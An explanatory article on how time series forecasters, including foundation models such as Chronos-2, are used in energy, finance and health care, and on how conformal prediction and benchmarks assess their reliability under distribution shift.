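# How reliable are time series forecasters in energy, finance and health, and why does it matter that their internal workings are opaque?

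## Forecasting models and the decisions that rest on them

A time series is a set of measurements in order of time, such as the hourly electricity demand of Texas, the daily profit or loss of a trading desk, or a patient's heart rate every few minutes. A forecaster is any model that uses the measurements so far to predict later values of the series or events connected with it. It can be a one-line formula or a neural network with hundreds of millions of parameters. Grid operators, banks and hospitals depend on forecasters, and they have to act before anyone can check whether the forecast was right.

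Many newer forecasters are opaque, meaning that their users can't tell from the model's workings why it gives one number and not another. Whether this opacity is dangerous in itself or merely uncomfortable depends on what forecasters produce, how they produce it and what people do with the result.

### Values, ranges and events

A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it looks. A point forecast gives one number for each step up to the horizon, such as 21,000 megawatts (MW) of demand at 6 p.m. tomorrow. A probabilistic forecast gives a range or a whole distribution, usually built from quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, or 90th percentile, of tomorrow's 6 p.m. demand is the level that demand has a 90% chance of staying below. The interval between the 5th and 95th percentiles should contain the outcome nine times in ten. The share of outcomes that do fall inside it is the forecast's coverage, which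 anyone with enough past forecasts can calculate.

Some models predict the probability of an event rather than a future value. A hospital early-warning model usually gives a probability, such as that of a patient needing intensive care within the next twelve hours, rather than a forecast of the patient's blood pressure at a particular time. Somebody then has to choose the probability at which a nurse gets an alert. A distribution over values can be used to calculate the probability of an event. For example, the chance that demand exceeds the available capacity is the share of the distribution above that level. But the full distribution can't be recovered from that probability alone.

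Even a good set of hourly quantiles doesn't determine the probability of events that span several hours. Suppose each of four hours tomorrow afternoon has a 5% chance of a power shortage. The chance of at least one shortage could be 5%, if the shortages always occur together, or nearly 19%, if they are independent. To estimate that chance, a forecaster has to produce whole trajectories across the four hours. *Timestral* (2026), a paper on forecasting architectures, notes that models that forecast one stretch after another can do this by sampling many possible futures.

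### What people decide on a forecast

Power stations can take hours to start, so a grid operator chooses the day before which ones to have running, a decision engineers call unit commitment. PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, uses its demand forecast for unit commitment and for approving requests to take generators and power lines out of service (PJM, 2023). A five-minute version of the forecast feeds the program that balances supply and demand during the day.

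Each decision needs a forecast over a different horizon. *Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting* (2026) assigns one to six hours to real-time dispatch, 12 to 36 hours to day-ahead commitment, and 48 to 168 hours to assessing whether there will be enough capacity. An operator must also hold more reserves when it expects larger forecast errors. The same paper describes day-ahead markets as clearing on forecast demand, but PJM's clears on the demand that buyers bid.

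On hot days, PJM's demand changes by about 2,600 MW for each degree Fahrenheit, compared with about 400 MW at the temperatures where demand is least sensitive. During a heat wave, an ordinary error in the temperature forecast can therefore throw off the demand forecast by the output of two or three big power stations.

A bank's market-risk model forecasts the distribution of the next day's trading result. Value at risk (VaR) is a low percentile of that distribution, expressed as a loss. If the 1% VaR is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors tie required capital to such model outputs, so a forecast that understates risk leaves the bank with too little capital to absorb losses, while one that overstates it ties up money that could be earning a return elsewhere.

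On a hospital ward, the forecast helps determine which patient a nurse or rapid-response team sees first. A patient it misses may die, while a false alarm takes up a few minutes of staff time and makes staff somewhat less willing to believe the next alarm.

### The best forecast when errors cost different amounts

In none of these cases does an error upward cost the same as an error downward, and this changes which number is the best forecast. Suppose that each megawatt of shortfall costs 9 and each megawatt of surplus costs 1. The operator has to secure some amount *x* before it knows demand *y*. Should it secure one megawatt more? If demand turns out higher than *x*, the extra megawatt saves 9. If demand turns out lower, it wastes 1. Write F(*x*) for the probability that demand stays below *x*. The extra megawatt is worth having as long as

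9 · (1 − F(*x*)) > 1 · F(*x*),

that is, as long as F(*x*) is below 0.9. The operator should stop at the 90th percentile, because 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. In general the right quantile is the cost of a unit of shortfall divided by the sum of the two unit costs.

Suppose demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20,000 and 21,000 MW, and each megawatt of surplus costs the operator 1 while each megawatt of shortfall costs 9. Securing the mean, 20,500 MW, costs 1,250 on average, while securing the 90th percentile, 20,900 MW, costs 450. Securing 21,000 MW, which rules out a shortfall, costs 500. The average cost is also 500 if the forecast labelled the 90th percentile is really the 80th, 20,800 MW. In this example, the mislabelled quantile adds 50 to the average cost, whereas using the mean, as if surplus and shortfall were equally costly, adds 800.

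There is a standard way to train a forecaster to hit a quantile. For a quantile level *q*, an outcome *y* and a forecast *ŷ*, the pinball loss is

*q* · max(*y* − *ŷ*, 0) + (1 − *q*) · max(*ŷ* − *y*, 0).

At *q* = 0.9, the pinball loss is 0.9 for every unit the forecast falls short and 0.1 for every unit it overshoots, which are the operator's costs divided by ten. Minimising the average loss therefore leads to a forecast of the 90th percentile. At *q* = 0.5, the two errors have equal weight, and minimising the loss leads to the median. Training on squared error leads to the mean instead, whatever the user's costs.

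The same argument applies to forecasts of events. If a missed deterioration does 9 units of harm and a needless visit does 1, the expected harm for a patient with risk *p* is 9*p* without an alert and 1 − *p* with one, so an alert is better once *p* exceeds 0.1. Right at that threshold, nine in ten alerts will be false, but the policy still minimizes expected harm. A bank has less freedom because regulations set the percentile it must use.

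All this assumes that costs are constant per unit. In a real shortage, the cost per megawatt rises, because reserves can cover the first missing megawatts but the last ones lead to blackouts. An operator facing such costs needs the whole upper part of the distribution rather than one quantile.

### Three families of forecaster

Statistical models are the oldest family of forecasting models. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as the same hour last week. Exponential smoothing averages past values, giving older ones less weight. ARIMA predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors, and a regression can include temperature or public holidays. These models have few parameters. Analysts typically fit exponential smoothing and ARIMA models to one series at a time, which is why Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025)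 call them local models in *Chronos-2*.

A neural network trained for one task uses the same parameters for every series in a dataset, such as those from a utility's substations. In *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks*, McMenamin and Monforte (1998) reported that electric utilities were starting to forecast next-day hourly demand with these networks, and explained them to economists as flexible nonlinear equations that can be estimated by least squares. Although ensembles of decision trees, such as gradient boosting, aren't neural networks, in practice they belong in this category because they also have to be trained afresh for each task.

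Time series foundation models are trained once on a large, mixed collection of series. Users then apply them zero-shot, with no training on their own data. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of its definition and excludes any model trained on data from a single domain. It also argues that the initial training is often not enough for dependable use. The remedies it covers are further training on local data, adding similar past cases to the input, combining several models, correcting the stated uncertainty, and compressing the model so that it needs less computing power. A foundation model adapted in these ways starts to resemble a network trained for one task, except that the organisation acting on the forecast played no part in most of the training.

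### How Chronos-2 produces a forecast

Chronos-2 is Amazon's foundation model, and it is convenient to study because its code and parameters are public. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes every step from input to output. For example, a grid operator might have eight weeks of hourly demand (1,344 values), the temperature for the same hours and a temperature forecast for tomorrow, and want to forecast demand for the next 24 hours.

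The program first rescales each series. It subtracts the historical mean μ, divides by the historical standard deviation σ and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine:

*z* = sinh⁻¹((*y* − μ)/σ).

This function is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out like a logarithm further away. With a mean of 30,000 MW and a standard deviation of 5,000 MW, a demand of 45,000 MW is three standard deviations above the mean and becomes about 1.8. A value ten standard deviations above the mean becomes about 3.0, so one outlier can't dominate. From here on, the network works with unitless numbers.

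Next, the program labels every time step with its position in time and a 1 if the value is known or a 0 if it isn't. It marks tomorrow's temperatures with a 1 because a forecast of them exists, and it enters tomorrow's demand as zeros marked with a 0.

The program then cuts each series into patches of 16 steps, which play the role that word fragments play in a language model. Eight weeks make 84 patches, and the 24 future hours, padded with zeros to 32, make two more. Each patch consists of 48 numbers (16 values and their two sets of labels), which a small network turns into one long vector.

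These vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers, whose basic operation is attention. Attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of other vectors and computes the weights from the vectors themselves. Chronos-2 alternates between two kinds of attention. Time attention mixes patches within one series, so the patch for tomorrow evening can use information from earlier evenings. Group attention mixes different series at the same point in time, so a demand forecast can use temperature. The user chooses which series are mixed by giving them the same group number.

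The network receives two columns of numbers, with no label identifying the second as temperature, and has to work out their relation from the eight weeks of history while its parameters stay fixed. Ansari and colleagues call this in-context learning. The single series in the training data were partly real, but every example of several series influencing one another was synthetic, made by coupling artificial series through random equations. The network's skill at relating demand to weather therefore did not come from training on real data that paired the two.

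Finally, an output layer turns the vectors for the future demand patches into 21 quantiles for each hour, from 0.01 to 0.99, in one pass. The program undoes the scaling with *ŷ* = μ + σ · sinh(*ẑ*) and returns megawatts. The developers trained the model on the pinball loss, summed over the 21 levels. The 0.01 and 0.99 levels matter for the uses above. A bank, for example, may need to estimate the loss it has a 1% chance of exceeding, but many earlier pretrained models stopped at 0.1 and 0.9.

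The model has 120 million parameters, few by the standards of language models, and accepts up to 8,192 past steps, or 341 days of hourly data. An hourly forecast for New Year's Day therefore can't use data from the previous New Year's Day unless the user supplies it in another form.

Google's TimesFM runs strictly forward in time, using the vector for each patch to forecast the stretch that follows. To forecast further ahead, as *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) explains, the program feeds the model's own forecasts back in as if they were data, so an early mistake becomes an input to later steps. The developers reduced the number of rounds by making output patches longer than input patches. They trained the original model on squared error, according to *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023), so it mainly produces point forecasts.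 The quantile forecasts in released versions are experimental.

### Which models are in use

Energy has the best public record, which shows mostly older types of model in daily use. PJM's 2023 briefing lists eight models for its hourly forecast, which looks seven days ahead: four neural networks tuned to different weather conditions, two methods that search for similar days in the past, and two blends. According to PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*, staff compare the models' curves and then use their judgement to raise or lower the forecast, and the similar-day search often does best on holidays. Itron's *A Practitioner’s Guide to Short-term Load Forecast Modeling* calls similar-day matching, regression and neural networks the industry's "bread and butter". Itron sells forecasting products, but PJM's list is consistent with that description.

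In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes forecasts, already in service, of how full the grid's batteries will be and of large flexible loads. These forecasts average seven models, nearly all built from decision trees, with a recurrent neural network for some extreme weather. ERCOT was still developing a detector of faulty market prices that would include transformer-based methods, and forecasting how customers respond to prices was only a possibility. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that utilities use AI for demand forecasting, but that is little evidence of which family of models they use.

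Foundation models appear mainly in research trials. *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (2024) applies TimesFM to value-at-risk, and *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests Chronos-2 on stocks and interest rates. Neither is evidence that a bank uses these models to set its capital.

In public health, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control runs an operational hub that combines respiratory-disease forecasts from independent teams, some using equations for how infections spread and others using plain statistics. Ansari and colleagues, who developed Chronos-2, tested it against the hub's combined forecast on data from 31 countries and found it competitive one week ahead and better beyond that. Hospital wards are even further from using models like Chronos-2 in practice. Their early-warning tools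 are typically point scores or event models fitted to patient records for that one purpose.

### When the data change

Every forecaster learns from past data. Distribution shift is a difference between that data and the data the forecaster receives in use, and the term covers quite different problems.

Sometimes a model's inputs change while their relationship to the outcome may well stay the same. In a crisis, a market-risk model fitted to several calm years receives price swings larger than any in its data. Its forecasts for the day after such swings might be right, but the fitting process never tested them.

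Sometimes the relationship between a model's inputs and the quantity it forecasts changes while the inputs look ordinary. PJM's charts for April in its Mid-Atlantic region show midday demand falling between 2016 and 2023, as customers installed solar panels behind their own meters. The same weather readings at a mild, sunny noon corresponded to less demand on the grid in 2023 than in 2016.

Sometimes only the measurement changes. Suppose the doctors in a hospital order a certain blood test only when they suspect sepsis, and a model learns to associate the presence of a result, whatever its value, with higher risk. If the hospital then makes the test routine at admission, the model will issue more alerts even though patients are no sicker than before.

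A demand forecast can miss because the weather forecast was wrong or because the relationship between demand and the model's inputs has changed, and telling these apart takes deliberate work. ERCOT publishes backcasts, in which it reruns its current demand models with the weather that actually occurred and compares the results with actual demand. The remaining error can't come from the weather forecast. If it grows from month to month, a changed relationship is a plausible cause.

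Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) point out in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* that the training data for foundation models are so large and varied that it isn't obvious what would count as a departure from them. That seems right, though users can still check whether this month's data at their own site look like last year's.

### Three sources of opacity

People call a forecaster a black box for at least three different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

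One source of opacity is secrecy, which disclosure could in principle remove. A vendor may sell forecasts without releasing the model, or release the model but say little about how it was developed. Jander and colleagues argue that foundation models make this worse, because an organisation that deploys one has less insight into its development than it had with a model of its own. They add that a flaw in a widely shared model affects every application that uses it at once.

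Complexity can make a model opaque even when it is public. Anyone can download Chronos-2 and repeat its calculations, but nobody could follow all 120 million parameters. A large enough average of decision trees has the same problem, although each tree is just a list of yes-or-no questions. According to ERCOT, this kind of complexity makes power engineers hesitate to trust a recommendation, and adoption has been slow partly because the models are hard to interpret.

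The last source of opacity is that the quantities inside the model have no known meaning, so disclosure can't remove it. This kind of opacity doesn't depend on complexity. A detailed simulation of a power grid may involve millions of steps, but every intermediate number is a voltage or a current at some place. A neural network with ten internal nodes can be computed by hand, yet no one can say what its fourth node stands for. In a regression, the coefficient on temperature is in megawatts per degree, and an engineer can compare it with experience. In Chronos-2, the corresponding relation exists only while the model computes a forecast, and it is spread over vectors that have no units or names.

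Complaints from industry often confuse poor record-keeping with the opacity of the models. Wilden quotes an expert who says most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. A utility can largely fix the first two by keeping better records, without understanding any network. Explaining why the system acted as it did is harder. Ansari and colleagues, who developed Chronos-2, don't claim to be able to do this, and they list as future work a way to extract from the model's internal representations which series it treats as driving others.

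## What theory guarantees when conditions change

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a record of a forecaster's past errors into forecast intervals with provable coverage. It uses nothing inside the model, so it works the same way for a seasonal naive forecast as for Chronos-2. However, the original proof requires the future to resemble the past, and the versions without that requirement guarantee less. If the original guarantee held in all conditions, opacity would matter much less to someone who only needs a reliable range.

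### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version keeps some data out of the model fitting. Suppose a utility fits a demand model on older data and then uses it to forecast 99 later hours. It sorts the absolute errors of those forecasts from smallest to largest and, for a 90% interval, takes the 90th. If that error is 800 MW, every new interval runs from 800 MW below the forecast to 800 MW above it.

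Adding the next forecast's error to the list makes 100 errors. If every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The outcome falls inside the interval when that rank is 90 or lower, so the interval has a 90% chance of containing it. In general, with *n* held-out errors and a target miss rate α, the utility takes the error with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With fewer than nine errors, the rank needed for a 90% interval is higher than *n*, and only an infinitely wide interval has guaranteed 90% coverage. A 99% interval needs at least 99 errors.

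Many forecasters already produce an interval whose width varies with the model's uncertainty. The utility can then define the error as the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, counted as negative if the outcome fell inside. Ranking these errors as before gives a single amount by which to move both ends outwards or inwards.

All this assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the errors, old and new together, is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, whatever the distribution is and however bad the model.

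Conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage if the newest error is equally likely to have any rank among the earlier ones, but time series rarely meet this condition. If a model's errors grow a little each month because customers keep installing solar panels, the newest error tends to be among the largest, and coverage drops below 90%. If each error were larger than all the earlier ones, the interval would miss every time. A sudden change of regime can also reduce coverage, because the 90th percentile of errors from a calm year can be far too small for a crisis. The loss of coverage is at most the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the share of errors below the cut-off before the change and the share after it. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, this largest difference was between 0.68 and 0.96 for the prediction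 tasks that failed worst.

In *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025) tested split conformal prediction on hourly demand in Texas, using two versions each of Chronos and TimesFM. Because these models need no fitting on local data, the researchers could use 8,248 of a year's 8,760 hours to measure errors. With a 90% target, coverage was between 81.7% and 89.8%, depending on the model and the horizon (one, three or seven days). With only 93 days of history, coverage was between 86.7% and 93.1%. Achour and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the lack of exchangeability.

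The experiment doesn't establish that recent errors are a better guide than a full year of them. For one-day forecasts, the intervals based on a full year were about 4% wider than those based on 93 days, yet they contained the actual value less often. Different test periods more likely explain the gap. In a two-year dataset, a test that follows a year of history has to fall in the second year, while one that follows 93 days can come earlier. Each figure also comes from only 20 test windows.

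### Adjusting the interval after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, found a way to do without exchangeability. Their method keeps the target miss rate α fixed but uses a working miss rate, α(*t*), that changes from one hour to the next. The interval for hour *t* comes from the 1 − α(*t*) quantile of past errors. Once the outcome is known, the program sets

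α(*t* + 1) = α(*t*) + γ · (α − err(*t*)),

where err(*t*) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a step size. With a 90% coverage target, α is 0.1. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005 in their experiments, so a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss.

If α(*t*) drops below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and the next outcome can't miss. If it rises above one, the interval is empty and the next outcome can't hit. The working rate therefore never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over *T* hours shows that the number of misses in excess of α*T* equals (α(1) − α(*T* + 1))/γ, and this is bounded because α(*T* + 1) is. Dividing by *T* gives the guarantee:

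|average of err(*t*) − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(*T*γ).

The proof makes no assumptions about the data. For a year of hourly load, with *T* = 8,760 and α(1) = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.905/43.8, or 0.0207, so average coverage stays within about 2.1 percentage points of 90%. Coverage can exceed 90% by more than it can fall below it. The working rate can fall by at most 0.105 from its starting value, which allows 21 more misses than the expected 876, but it can rise by 0.905, which allows 181 fewer. Coverage over the year must therefore be between 89.8% and 92.1%, even if the weather, the customers and the model's quality change.

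### How a whole day can be missed

Suppose a storm arrives when α(*t*) is 0.1, and demand falls outside the interval every hour. After 22 misses, the working rate is 0.001 and the interval is about as wide as the largest error on record. If the storm produces larger errors than that, the 23rd hour is a miss too. The working rate drops below zero and the interval becomes infinite only after that miss. Seven hits just before the storm would have raised α(*t*) to 0.1035, enough to allow a 24th miss.

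Hourly forecast intervals with 90% coverage over a year can therefore miss every hour of a day-long storm. The storm accounts for only 24 of the year's roughly 876 misses. Nine days without a miss bring coverage over the ten days to 90%, so the intervals could miss one whole day in every ten and still have 90% coverage. The intervals are widest at the end of the storm and in the calm days after it.

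This is the worst case, and the intervals may widen in time if the record includes earlier storms. But the calculation is optimistic in assuming that each outcome is known before the next forecast. A day-ahead forecast covers all 24 hours at once, so the intervals can't be corrected while the storm lasts. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem.

Somers (2026), in *The Cost of Coverage*, measured how much the delay matters at two wind farms in Great Britain. He compared several adaptive rules with plain recalibration on the latest errors (up to 1,000), scoring intervals on width and misses. Even with the best adaptive rule chosen in hindsight, the average gain was 3.5% for forecasts 30 minutes ahead and 1.2% for three hours ahead. At 24 hours, the adaptive rules were 1.0% worse. A large step size can also make intervals much wider. For day-ahead forecasts from a gradient-boosting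 model at one farm, plain recalibration reached 90% coverage with intervals averaging 41% of the farm's capacity. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.05 also reached 90%, but its intervals averaged 71%.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock volatility. They examined 12 stocks and presented results for four on which intervals with a fixed miss rate had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. The adaptive intervals' coverage stayed near 90% in every case. However, they measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time, so missing every day of one week lowers it by only one percentage point.

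A very steady average doesn't show that a forecaster is well calibrated. If a perfect forecaster had an independent 10% chance of missing each hour, its yearly total would vary around 876 with a standard deviation of 28. In more than a fifth of years, the total would exceed the adaptive method's limit of 21 extra misses. To stay under that limit, the adaptive method has to widen its intervals after runs of bad luck, even though conditions haven't changed.

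In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) worked out how strict the requirement on the average can be before it does this kind of damage. Suppose the average must stay within a constant times *T*^(−β) of the target, whatever the data. For β up to 1/2, a method can meet the requirement and, when conditions are stable, keep its coverage at each moment as close to the target as split conformal prediction does, apart from constant factors. The method applies split conformal prediction and intervenes only when the average is about to leave the permitted band. Above 1/2, the accumulated error in coverage must grow faster, in proportion to *T*^β. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step has β = 1, the strictest case. An operator who cares about coverage in each hour may be better off with a looser guarantee on the average.

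### Coverage in the hours that matter

Average coverage gives little information about when the misses happen. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a deliberately useless method as a check on coverage figures. For a 90% target, nine of every ten intervals it issues are infinite and one is empty, so it achieves exactly 90% coverage on any series without providing any information about that series.

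Ideally, an interval would have 90% coverage under each set of conditions, such as −10°C with a strong wind on a Monday evening. This is called conditional coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs that no method can guarantee it for every possible distribution unless its intervals have infinite expected length. Roughly, this is because no past hour matches the present one exactly when conditions vary continuously. Without some assumption that similar conditions lead to similar outcomes, past data cannot limit what could happen now.

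Calibration can achieve coverage within broad groups. Somers sorted past errors by forecast wind speed (below 5 metres per second, 5 to 11, and above 11) and calibrated each group separately. Pooled calibration had covered about 90% of outcomes overall, but several models covered too many in low winds and too few in high winds. With separate groups, every model covered 87% to 92% of outcomes when high wind was forecast, and the intervals were 2% to 4% narrower on average. Across all periods of high wind, the energy falling outside the intervals dropped by more than 40%.

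The groups depend on the forecast wind, though, because the actual wind isn't known in advance. In 16% of the periods when the wind turned out to be high, the weather forecast had predicted average wind. Coverage in those periods was about 55% whether Somers used the models' original intervals, pooled calibration or separate groups, because no correction at the farm could separate such periods from ordinary ones.

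The gap is wider for electricity prices. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) tested day-ahead forecasts for Great Britain on all 8,759 hours of their 2025 data, including 52 hours when the price exceeded £200 per megawatt-hour. They applied conformal correction to a recurrent neural network and compared it with a forest of decision trees, a standard regression benchmark and a weighted combination of all three models.

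| 90% intervals, 2025 | Coverage, all hours | Coverage above £200 | Average width (£/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.5% | 11.5% | 32.5 |
| Neural network, fixed conformal correction | 91.2% | 11.5% | 34.3 |
| Neural network, rolling conformal correction | 90.0% | 19.2% | 34.1 |
| Regression benchmark | 89.3% | 6% | 37.4 |
| Forest of decision trees | 91.7% | 71% | 36.6 |
| Combination of the three models | 90.0% | 65% | 32.8 |

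The rolling correction brought overall coverage to exactly 90% and covered the price in ten of the 52 expensive hours, up from six. It could hardly do more, because it moved the upper end of every interval on a given day by the same amount, calculated from the errors of the previous 60 days. Covering the price spikes would have meant adding a large margin to thousands of ordinary hours.

Even an ideal forecaster would cover less than 90% of these 52 hours, because they were selected afterwards for their extreme prices. But all the models faced the same hours, so selection doesn't explain the difference between 11.5% and 71%. Agrawal and O'Sullivan attribute it to how the models form their upper quantiles. The forest takes them from actual prices in its training data, which can include earlier spikes, while the neural network learns a smooth curve that flattens those spikes. Replacing or combining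 models helped far more than correcting a single model's intervals. But the forest can't predict a quantile above the highest price in its training data.

### Reweighting the past

Another approach is to give more weight to past errors from conditions like those expected now. Suppose 1% of past hours were above 40°C, and half of next week's hours will be. Each past hour above 40°C then gets a weight of 50, and every other hour gets a weight of about 0.5. In general, the weight is the probability of the conditions in the new period divided by their probability in the old one. As Gibbs and Candès explain, the resulting intervals have valid coverage if this ratio is known or very accurately estimated, and if the relationship between conditions and outcomes has stayed the same.

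The second requirement rules out cases like PJM's territory, where rooftop solar panels lowered demand on the grid for the same weather. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) combines weighting with a separate training step to address such changes. According to the paper, methods designed to withstand the worst possible change tend to produce inefficiently wide intervals.

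When the new conditions have no precedent, the ratio is undefined. If no past hour was above 45°C, its denominator is zero and there are no past errors to weight. With only three such hours, the method has to infer the whole range of possible errors from three numbers. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes this limit explicit by guaranteeing coverage only for changes whose ratio stays below a fixed bound and belongs to a class chosen in advance. Any finite interval for an unprecedented heat wave has to rely on data from milder weather, and the record can't show whether that is justified.

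Finance has the same difficulty. *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (2026) calibrates a portfolio's value at risk by giving more weight to past days in a similar market regime. This can raise the risk estimate before losses occur, whereas adaptive methods respond only after a miss, but it gives up the long-run guarantee. A known result limits how much coverage weighted methods with fixed weights can lose, but the limit depends on how far the distribution of the data has moved since the most heavily weighted days. At the start of a new kind of crisis, nobody has the data to calculate that distance.

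### Replies to the charge of weakness

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, agree that intervals can be useless even when their average coverage over time is correct. They propose measuring the gap at each moment between the target and the actual probability of coverage, given everything observed so far, and adding up the gaps. Their method continually tests whether the distribution of errors has changed and, when it detects a change, renews the set of errors it uses for calibration. They prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no method can achieve a smaller total in the worst case. The proof assumes that the data are independent over time, which hourly demand and market losses seldom are. After a sudden change, even the best method needs some new errors before it can set the width of its intervals correctly.

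Other guarantees require correct average coverage in many groups at once. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows how learning algorithms can achieve this as data arrive, for groups that the user can identify before each forecast. A grid operator could require 90% coverage on forecast heat-wave days as well as over the whole year. This seems the most useful of the stronger guarantees, because it applies to hours the operator already knows are dangerous. It still permits a run of misses within a group, and it can't help when the forecast puts an hour in the wrong group, as happened at Somers's wind farms.

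In health care, the natural group is often the individual patient. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal methods on recordings of brain activity used to classify seizures. Differences between patients reduced coverage, and personalised calibration raised it by more than 20 percentage points without making the sets of possible diagnoses much larger.

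*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini et al., 2026) applied online conformal methods to three leading AI weather models, GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS. The models' own coverage was poor in places, especially for extremes, and the correction repaired it without worsening other measures of forecast quality. The paper describes the guarantee as free of distributional assumptions. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that when data can change arbitrarily, such a guarantee ensures coverage only on average over the stream of forecasts.

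Time series foundation models have had less attention. Xie and colleagues list three newer conformal methods that nobody had evaluated on these models by mid-2026. One of the methods, JANET, builds a single prediction region for a whole stretch of future hours. For an operator facing a day-long storm, that is closer to what is needed than 24 separate hourly intervals.

A more modest defence is that a broken guarantee can warn users that a model is failing. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models of chronic kidney disease, which aren't time series forecasters but face the same problem. With a 90% target, coverage fell from 97% on data like those used for calibration to between 22% and 25% on MIMIC, a database of hospital patients. Two of the models still gave a single answer for nearly every MIMIC patient, so they looked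 certain even though they were wrong about three times in four. The drop in coverage could be measured only because the true diagnoses were already available, whereas a hospital using such a model on new patients would have to wait for them.

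## What forecasting benchmarks measure and where they mislead

Conformal prediction can correct a forecaster's intervals, but it doesn't help a buyer choose which forecaster to start from. For that, people use benchmarks, which are public collections of past series with fixed rules for making and scoring forecasts. Because nobody can judge an opaque model by reading its equations, benchmark scores are much of the evidence for trusting it.

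### From past series to a score

Benchmark developers choose a set of series and hide the end of each one. A model receives the values up to a cutoff and forecasts the next stretch, such as 24 hours. Then the cutoff moves forward, the model receives the values it has just tried to predict, and it forecasts again. Averaging the scores over these rolling windows makes the result depend less on luck at any one cutoff. The developers also score a simple baseline, usually the seasonal naive forecast, on the same windows.

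An error of 500 MW is small for Texas and enormous for a town, so benchmarks rescale errors before combining them. For point forecasts, the usual measure is the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = (mean of |*y*(*t*) − *ŷ*(*t*)| over the test window) / (mean of |*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *m*)| over the history).

Here *m* is the number of steps in a season, such as 24 for hourly data with a daily cycle. If demand has differed by an average of 1,000 MW from the same hour a day earlier, and a model's average error is 600 MW, its MASE is 0.6. The denominator is calculated from past data, so a model with a MASE above 1 in a stormy week can still be more accurate than the seasonal naive forecast for that week.

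For probabilistic forecasts, the standard measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *x*, then

CRPS(F, *y*) = ∫ (F(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*,

where 1{*x* ≥ *y*} is 0 below the actual outcome *y* and 1 from there upwards. A lower score is better. Take a forecast that demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20,000 and 21,000 MW. Its CRPS is 83 MW if demand turns out to be 20,500 MW and 333 MW if it turns out to be 21,000. For a point forecast, the CRPS is simply the absolute error, so a forecast of 20,500 scores 0 in the first case and 500 in the second. If the stated range is right, the full distribution averages 167 MW and the point forecast 250 MW.

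The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels from 0 to 1, but benchmarks use only a few levels. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses nine, from 0.1 to 0.9. A bank's 1% VaR lies outside that range, so estimates of it don't affect the model's score.

The last step is to combine the results across datasets. One method ranks the models on each dataset and averages the ranks, which ignores the size of the differences between models. The other divides each model's error by the baseline's and takes the geometric mean of these ratios, so halving the error on one dataset cancels out doubling it on another. Subtracting that mean from 1 gives what Shchur and colleagues call the skill score. A skill score of 47% means that a model's errors are typically 53% of the seasonal naive forecast's.

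### GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), the forecasting benchmark with the most entries, contains 144,000 series in 23 datasets from seven fields, including energy, health care and finance. It reserves the last 10% of each dataset for testing. Many datasets appear at several sampling frequencies and up to three forecast horizons, the longest 15 times the shortest, making 97 test configurations in all. The benchmark also provides a separate collection of about 230 billion data points for training.

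fev-bench has 100 tasks built from 96 datasets, generally with one realistic horizon each, such as 168 hours for hourly energy demand. In 46 tasks the model also receives related information such as weather or prices, which GIFT-Eval never provides. This matters a great deal for electricity. On 42 tasks with related series that change over time, using them raised Chronos-2's skill score from 40.9% to 47.0%. In health, fev-bench's sources include British COVID-19 counts and European surveillance of respiratory viruses, which have little in common with one patient's vital signs.

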